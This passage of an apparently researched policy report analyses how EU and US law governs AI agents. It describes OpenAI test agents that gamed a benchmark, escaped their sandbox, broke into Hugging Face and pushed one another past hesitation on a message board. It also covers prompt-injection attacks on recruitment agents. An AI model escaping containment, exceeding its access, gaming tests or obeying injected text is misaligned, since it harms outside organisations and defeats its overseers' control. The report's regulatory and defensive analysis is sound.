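The Act also does not require an explanation of every output. A provider may be able to detect a change in an agent's behaviour without knowing its cause. For example, it could run the same 400 test CVs through the agent each month and compare the results. If the agent shortlisted 40% of them at the first assessment, random variation would rarely move that share by more than about seven percentage points between two runs. A larger change would prompt an investigation, as could a fall in the ranking of one group of candidates.

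The monthly test could miss a gradual shift of two or three points, and it would probably miss a planted note that affects only one agency's candidates. A provider therefore also needs the memory log. It is unsettled whether saving notes counts as continuing to learn, which determines whether the exception for changes planned in advance applies.

The argument is strongest against agents that retrain themselves on live data or depend on outside models and tools whose owners change them without notice. A company could not safely sell such an agent for recruitment under the Act. For most other designs, providers can meet the condition Nannini and colleagues identify if they accept less adaptable agents. Their conclusion is also limited to what is "currently" the case, since no harmonised standard yet explains how to trace drift.

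### The draft standards

Two of the planned European standards matter most for hijacking and oversight. prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity under Article 15, and prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. In early 2026 both were confidential working drafts that had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The European standards bodies had agreed to skip a later vote on their most delayed drafts so that they could finish by the end of the year.

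The standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. By October 2026, only one had been published, and it covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures. The rest, including the two for security and oversight, were still in development.

The quality standard may help the firm that sells the recruitment agent organise its work, but following it cannot show that the agent resists prompt injection or that a recruiter can stop the agent. The firm has to demonstrate both itself, using the text of the Act, its own tests and voluntary sources such as OWASP's list. Even after the draft standards are finished, the firm would still have to do this until the Commission cites them in the Official Journal.

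It is also uncertain how well the drafts will deal with agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the cybersecurity draft flags open-ended code execution as a risk, and its scope includes where to enforce an agent's privileges. But OWASP's agentic list appeared too late for the drafters to use, and The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted in a report that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Outsiders cannot judge this properly until the texts are public.

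The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. It sets no date for them, although a recital says supporting measures should be ready in time for the new deadlines. A provider that waits for both the guidelines and the standards could have little time left before December 2027. Providers can start sooner on an inventory of everything the agent can do, the data and systems it connects to and the people it affects. Nannini and colleagues consider this inventory the provider's basic compliance task.

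## The 2026 escapes from test environments and the rules for model developers

Companies that develop the models underlying agents have separate duties and are not covered by the AI Act's high-risk duties. In the summer of 2026, several of these companies disclosed that agents they were testing had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, no attacker was involved, and the agents crossed limits without being told to while trying to complete a test.

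### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software so that it can decide which safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software only through a shared internal server, which could reach the internet.

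The agents escaped through that server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
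| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights on the server |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents takes the server down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | With the server rebuilt, agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, starting with login credentials that were openly available online |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
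| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, its staff trace the intrusion to their own models, and the company says so publicly |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this activity was. They had the server secured and rebuilt, and testing resumed. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intruder on its own, and it told the public about the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its tests.

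### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to reward hacking, a form of specification gaming in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The agents searched for the answers online. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar shortcuts, which may have encouraged this behavior.

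Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But they had read that the published version of the test checks how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find an approved solution. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores. A risk assessment based only on what the agents could gain by breaking out would have missed the danger.

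The message board made matters worse because agents with separate tasks could use it to share discoveries, divide up the work, and influence one another. When one agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The problem resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from the company's own agents.

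Some outsiders objected to calling the agents "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward is right that OpenAI set the goal, but it had not asked the agents to attack another company, and some of the agents recognised in their reasoning that they were probably not allowed to.

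### Damage and corrective steps

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied private test data into a public dataset. The damage extended to other companies' customers. OpenAI found that agents had used four accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. They had also taken control of part of an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

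OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It also delayed some training, told the server software's maker about the flaws and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI's technical report sets out longer-term measures, including tighter limits on network access, regular automated security testing, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central team to handle incidents.

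According to the technical report, the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products would also have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had switched off protection it needed. But this claim is easier to make after the incident. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitoring for its review of the models' reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how well that monitoring would detect new kinds of unsafe activity.

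In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explained that staff had first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The break-in was still the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had found.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. It cites reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI breached an outside firm during security testing. Many of the developers' own researchers guess that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, and nobody can rule this out while monitoring is weak. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling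 Them* that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say some practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The table compares the ten practices with events at OpenAI that predate them.

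| Stage | Practices | Related events at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Agents shared a server that could reach the internet |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitors | A team noticed the activity in May, but those in charge in July did not know its significance |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board |
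| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after tracing the intrusion on 20 July |

The seventh practice might have made the most difference. OpenAI had a clear opportunity to stop the agents in early July, when it took the server apart and rebuilt it. If it had first found out how they were reaching the internet, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have happened.

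Many of the technical controls, such as least privilege, also appear in other guidance. Others reflect the events of the summer more directly. The agencies advise developers to discard infrastructure after one use, so that agents cannot leave notes for later agents, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. Developers should look for ways in which agents could persist in a system, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored. They should also prepare automated responses to particular scenarios and a way to terminate an agent quickly.

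The agencies recommend a strict list of approved network connections, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's sandboxes already restricted the agents to one approved service, and the agents escaped through it. The attack on Microsoft's Copilot likewise used an approved domain. A list of approved connections therefore needs to be combined with monitoring and a check of what each approved service can reach.

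Developers should test their controls with both people and AI systems, but use AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The limit is sensible because an agent that looks for holes in a sandbox may escape through one. CyberScoop interprets the advice as a broader warning against relying only on AI to restrain AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely on AI systems for nearly all such monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

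Under the second practice, organisations should run drills, agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, set up a channel for outside reports and work with independent auditors. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. However, OpenAI also used CrowdStrike. A conventional security firm can trace which servers an agent entered but may be less able than these research groups to explain why the model went there.

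According to CyberScoop, the agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. At OpenAI, the people deciding in July lacked information that colleagues had had since May, so involving executives would help only if such warnings reached them.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one involving significant actions that nobody instructed and that break an operator's limits. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect an outsider. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

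The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition. The unauthorised internet access in May probably does too, because the agent defeated an explicit control, but a company could argue that it was not yet "significant". The agencies have left a common method for scoring severity to future work, so for now each developer decides for itself what counts as significant.

The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The two can coincide, as they did at Hugging Face, but an agent that moves a machine without permission may cause only a control incident. OpenAI's response in early July shows why the distinction matters, because the company closed the security holes it had found but did not correct the agents' tendency to look for more.

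The agencies count actions caused by a backdoor or by prompt injection as instructed, and so exclude both. They do not explain the choice at length, but it follows from their focus on the agent as the source of the problem. If an attacker directed the agent, investigators need to find the attacker and block the route the text took. If nobody directed it, they need to examine the model's training, the task and the limits around it. Counting the two kinds of action together would make it hard to tell whether models were becoming less controllable or attackers more active.

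The exclusion is narrow. The agencies say only that they would not treat the injected actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so an injection can still contribute to one. The table gives probable interpretations for a recruitment agent.

| What led to the action | Example | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker asked for it | A CV tells the agent to email out the applicant database, and it does | No |
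| An attacker set the goal and the agent chose the method | A CV asks for first place. The ranking is locked, so the agent uses a manager's password that the CV never mentioned | Arguably yes, because nobody directed the use of the password |
| Another of the employer's agents asked for it | One agent, unprompted, tells a second to ignore an access limit | Yes, because the request came from neither the operator nor an adversary |
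| Nobody knows | The database has gone, and no one kept the text the agent read | Impossible to say |

The definition has no default classification for events with unknown causes. This need not delay the first response, because the operator has to stop the agent, cancel its credentials and preserve the evidence whatever the cause. It matters more afterwards, because a company that blames an unknown attacker can keep the event out of its count of control incidents and may avoid awkward questions about its model. It is safer to treat the event as both kinds of incident until the evidence rules one out. That requires a record of everything the model read and what it did, which the provider of a high-risk system would also need.

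NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it would cover an incident with a mixed cause. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

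### The organisations that agents harm

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some support in the practices themselves, which the agencies address to developers, who control the agents, the logs and the decision to tell anyone. Because the practices are voluntary, an organisation in Hugging Face's position cannot require a developer to follow them, and they give it no right to a warning, to the evidence or to compensation.

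In July, Hugging Face had to detect the intruder, contain it and begin reconstructing the attack before OpenAI got in touch. A smaller company might not have noticed the intruder. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide computing resources worth $100 million for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. Delangue could make such demands because Hugging Face is well known in the industry, but the owners of the four accounts on other services may not be.

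In the agencies' defence, an organisation benefits most if the agent never reaches it, and only the developer can ensure that. The practices also include coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. A victim can already use NIST's general guidance to respond to an intrusion, since the same steps apply whether the intruder is a person or an agent. But none of this helps the victim find out whose agent was responsible. Following the UK's advice that agents should carry identifying information would help, although an agent that breaks out of a sandbox may not keep that information.

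### EU duties for the most capable models

In the EU, some of the equivalent duties are binding. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model could therefore be designated partly because it works well as an agent.

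Article 55 requires these providers to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. The Commission identifies several passages in the Code's safety and security chapter that concern agents. The table includes these and the passages on security and incidents.

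| Subject | Where | What the provider has to consider or do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Appendix 1.3.1 | Consider whether the model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods |
| Tools and oversight | Appendix 1.3.3 | Consider which tools the model can reach and how closely people supervise it |
| Testing | Appendix 3.2 | Test the model with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use |
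| Safeguards for agents | Measure 5.1 | Consider measures such as identifying agents and monitoring them for incidents |
| Security | Commitment 6 | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access or release |
| Serious incidents | Commitment 9 | Investigate, document and report them |

The Code's testing provisions expect evaluators to draw out a model's full abilities, because gentle testing will underestimate them. OpenAI was trying to do this when it removed its filters for ExploitGym. Developers who comply will therefore keep running tests in which an escape would be dangerous, and they need stronger containment for those tests than for ordinary work.

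The security commitment would cover this only in part, because it is mainly meant to keep the model from being stolen or released. It does treat the model as a possible insider threat that might copy its own weights, and it suggests sandboxes as one protection. The commitment applies better to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster than to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in fits better under risk assessment, because cyberattacks and loss of control are among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

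The Code avoids the American problem of mixed causes because a provider does not have to decide whether an attacker or the model was responsible before it reports a serious incident. It must report if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, and it must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An escape that harmed nobody would probably not qualify, whereas the US agencies would count it as a control incident or a near miss.

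These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model through technical access that may include source code, and require a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. For a large company, the maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission gained these powers, so OpenAI could dispute a fine for its conduct in July. It would have a weaker case against a fine for breaching duties that continued into August, such as keeping its risk assessment up to date.

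### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's October account of the EU inquiry. The Act's text gives them considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and OpenAI described the model that did most of the damage as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Excluding tests also has a practical argument in its favor, since developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and some might test less thoroughly if a failed test could bring a fine.

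The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. That word would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that the duties apply throughout. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they assume that the model eventually reaches the market.

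Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI had planned a contained test, but the agents left the test environment and broke into a working company. A court could hold that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, or that a developer loses the exemption once its test affects outsiders. The first reading is closer to the definition, while the second better serves the Act's purpose of protecting people from harm.

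A recital also exempts a provider from the model duties when it uses its own model purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If the private data taken from Hugging Face included personal information, OpenAI would find it harder to meet the last condition.

The exemption looks much stronger for the unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI described only the prototype as pre-release, and testing a model after its release is not testing "prior to" release. If agents from an exempt experiment attacked a released model's infrastructure, the duty to secure that infrastructure would still apply. The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these points.

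### The EU and US inquiries

The Commission may soon have to take a position. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not establish a breach, and the companies could raise the research exemption in their defence.

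The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is instead investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

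The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no research exemption like the EU's. It does not need to show that a developer broke the October practices, and because they are voluntary, it could not penalise a company merely for ignoring them. For a deception case, it would compare what a company told customers about safety with what it did. For an unfairness case, it would have to show that consumers suffered substantial harm, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that no benefit outweighed it. An agent that breaks into a stranger's account fits the unfairness test better than one that damages only its developer's own servers.

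## EU data protection and cybersecurity law

EU data protection law already applies to both the recruitment agent and an agent that only answers customers' emails and issues small refunds, and many of the companies that sell or use these agents also have duties under EU cybersecurity law. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, by contrast, will not apply to the recruitment agent before December 2027 and will never apply to the customer service agent.

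| Law | Who has duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that process personal data | Since May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Since January 2025 |
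| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers of defective products | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Security of personal data

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing. If a stranger's email makes an AI customer service agent reveal other people's orders, Article 32 applies just as it would if the stranger had used a stolen password.

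A filter alone is unlikely to be appropriate where a hijacked agent could expose many people's data. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported success rates near zero. Restricting the agent's database account as well is usually cheap.

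In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. For an agent, good evidence would include a record of what it could access, why it needed that access and how it performed against adaptive attacks. Fines for breaching Article 32 of the GDPR can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

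### Who is responsible when an agent acts

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent cannot be either, so an employer cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the agent opened a database of job applicants on its own.

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance on agentic AI on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other system a controller might choose. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*,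 it distinguishes execution, which an agent can do autonomously, from responsibility, which stays with the organisation.

Agents make it harder to determine each company's role because they may contact several other companies during one task. The AEPD asks what role each company would have if a person did the same work.

| What happens | The other company's role |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up a shop's opening hours without identifying anyone | None under the GDPR |
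| The agent sends customers' messages to a language model run by another company | Processor |
| The organisation rents the whole agent as a service | Processor |
| A clinic's agent sends a patient's treatment costs to an insurer | Separate controller |

The controller must document these data flows, which is difficult if the agent can choose any service it finds. The AEPD recommends a list of approved services for each purpose. It also warns that an agent trying to reach a news site, for example, might accept terms or consent to data collection on a user's behalf, creating an unintended legal relationship.

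A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, normally becomes a controller for that use. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and reports that the companies have committed not to do it. The commission was also concerned that people who write to an agent's user probably do not know that an agent can read their messages.

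The AEPD also opposes blaming the employee who approved a harmful action. It says a reviewer's responsibility needs to be clearly assigned and limited, and cannot replace the controller's own care in designing the process and choosing the agent. An employer that knows reviewers often miss hijacked results would therefore have a poor defence if it relied on a recruiter's approval.

### Automated decisions

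Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

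If the recruitment agent ranks 200 applicants and invites five without human review, it has effectively rejected the other 195. A recital to the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Adding a recruiter at the end may not take the process outside Article 22. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where lenders relied heavily on it. A ranking that recruiters almost always follow could be treated the same way.

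The AEPD lists criteria for judging whether human review is effective. Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, enough training and information to assess it, and the means to intervene in time. They should also be free from pressure to agree. A recruiter who approves a shortlist in ten seconds would struggle to meet these criteria.

Most of the customer service agent's decisions are too minor to fall under Article 22. Refusing a €20 refund would rarely have a significant effect, although closing an account that someone depends on might. The AEPD notes that actions outside Article 22 can still harm people, such as when an agent emails a file to the wrong person. It recommends making such actions reversible where possible, which for email means delaying or checking the message before it is sent.

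### Separate and erasable memory

An agent may mix notes from different tasks in its memory, a problem that conventional databases often do not have. In one of the AEPD's examples, a customer service agent keeps personal data from every case in a single long-term memory. Another customer could use prompt injection to extract some of it. A password a user supplied for one purpose could also become available during an unrelated task.

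The AEPD recommends considering separate memory for each purpose, case and user. The risk determines how strict the separation needs to be. For the recruitment agent, an employer could give each vacancy its own store and keep company policies, which contain no applicants' data, in a shared one. If ordinary code enforced the separation, a hijacked agent working on one vacancy could not retrieve notes about another.

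People can ask a controller to correct or erase their data, and the AEPD says developers must design agents to allow this. If a rejected applicant makes a valid erasure request, the employer has to search the agent's notes and logs as well as the applicant database. Suppliers may also hold copies. Telling the agent to ignore the applicant's details would leave the data in place, and the AEPD distinguishes such an instruction from switching memory off.

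Logs need limits because, when several agents share one language model, its log can become a central record of everyone whose data they handle. The AEPD suggests that the model's own log record only the source and type of each request, while separate logs for each purpose hold the content an investigator would need. It also recommends setting deletion deadlines and switching off persistent memory for risky subtasks. Switching off memory stops a malicious instruction from carrying over to the next task.

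In October 2026 the authority gave similar advice to individual users. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the authority told them to set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent authorisations and review the agents' memory and history.

### From the lethal trifecta to the rule of 2

The AEPD's guidance includes a simple test for deciding which combinations of access are too dangerous. The test comes partly from the software developer Simon Willison. In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison listed 14 earlier examples of such attacks, in products from ChatGPT to Slack.

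The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads a malicious email and deletes a company's files has done serious harm without sending anything out. On 31 October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadened the idea, also drawing on a rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code that handles untrusted input. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

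- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- **B:** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally".

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously and needs at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

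The AEPD adopted this as its "rule of 2" and illustrated it with an agent that answers email automatically. The organisation should not allow the agent to read messages from anyone, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and act without supervision all at once. The table shows the three permitted combinations applied to recruitment.

| Properties kept | The AEPD's condition | A recruitment version | What could still go wrong |
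|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No automatic action without human supervision | The agent ranks CVs and drafts invitations, and a recruiter sends them | Hidden text distorts the ranking |
| B and C | Guarantees that the information it reads is sound | The agent schedules interviews from records that staff have checked | It misreads a request and deletes valid records |
| A and C | No access to sensitive or personal data | The agent answers anonymous questions about vacancies | It gives applicants false information |

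### Where the rule of 2 fails

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address what it considers lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. This omission is serious for job applicants, because a false ranking is such a result and could keep someone from being hired. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so an agent with only B and C can still destroy records.

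Willison welcomed Meta's rule but soon objected to its diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B should not be able to change anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

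The reply answers Willison's objection only if the operator correctly identifies which systems are sensitive. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list would probably not have considered a booking website sensitive. Also, Ayzenberg's definition refers to consequences for the agent's user, but the person harmed in that case was the stranger.

Memory can also defeat the rule. Meta applies it to one session, and treats a session as new if it starts with fresh context. But an agent could read a malicious email in one session, save a note about it, and act on that note in another session with access to private data. Each session would appear to satisfy the rule. The AEPD's version partly addresses this because it counts changing long-term memory as an action. Under that version, an agent that reads untrusted text and has access to sensitive data should not save such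 notes unsupervised.

The AEPD's wording creates a different difficulty because the text an agent reads is often personal data too. A CV is both untrusted input and information about a person, so an agent that ranks CVs always has both A (untrusted input) and B (personal data). The rule applies equally to an agent that can see one applicant's CV and an agent that can see the whole database, although the second could do far more damage. An employer that followed the rule without also applying least privilege would miss the easiest protection against a leak.

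For agents such as these, the rule often requires human approval, which studies of reviewers show has weaknesses. Meta itself warns that a user might blindly confirm a request. The AEPD fairly describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a good starting point for analysis. It can quickly exclude some dangerous designs, but an agent that passes still needs a full risk assessment.

### When an agent comes under the Cyber Resilience Act

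The GDPR applies to the organisation that uses an agent to process personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. These products include a desktop agent that a company sells to customers. The Act does not cover software that an employer writes only for its own use, because the employer does not place it on the market.

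Online services are harder to classify. The Act covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so a desktop agent's cloud server is part of the product. A service that customers use only through an ordinary web browser is generally outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a language model that the manufacturer rents from another company, because it covers remote processing only if the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for its development. Even if the model is not covered as part of the product, the manufacturer has to assess the risks of relying on it.

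Open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, although organisations that systematically support such software for commercial use have lighter duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act also becomes relevant to programming agents when their code goes into a product the Act covers. The manufacturer is then responsible for a security flaw in that code, even if no employee wrote it.

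Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include general principles of secure design that translate fairly directly to agents.

| Requirement | A possible measure for an agent |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings | New installations cannot email outside addresses until the customer allows it |
| Protection against unauthorised access | Each tool checks the agent's identity and permissions |
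| A limited attack surface | The agent ignores attachments its task does not need |
| Measures to reduce the impact of an incident | The agent's account covers one customer or vacancy at a time |
| Records of relevant activity | The log includes tool calls and changes to data |
| Secure removal of data | The customer can permanently delete the agent's memory |

Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must keep a list of software components, test the product regularly, publish a way to report flaws and provide security updates without delay. Recording an agent's model version and tool descriptions would also be sensible, since a change to either can make an old attack work again.

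Nannini and colleagues report that a European standards body is preparing 17 standards for particular products under the Act, including browsers. These standards may matter for browser agents because the Act classifies browsers as "important" products, whose manufacturers can assess their own compliance only if they follow suitable standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, they need an outside assessment.

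Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products sold before then. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because researchers found it before any known attack. The tampering with Amazon Q probably would have been a reportable incident, because the definition includes events capable of introducing malicious code into a product.

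### Whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

From December 2027, manufacturers may not place products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". This could be a serious problem for agents, because their susceptibility to prompt injection is known and attackers have repeatedly shown that they can exploit it.

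On a literal reading, then, nobody could sell an agent that reads untrusted text, because no developer can guarantee that its model will resist every injection. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, under which manufacturers apply the detailed requirements based on a risk assessment and aim for an appropriate level of security, which allows some risk to remain.

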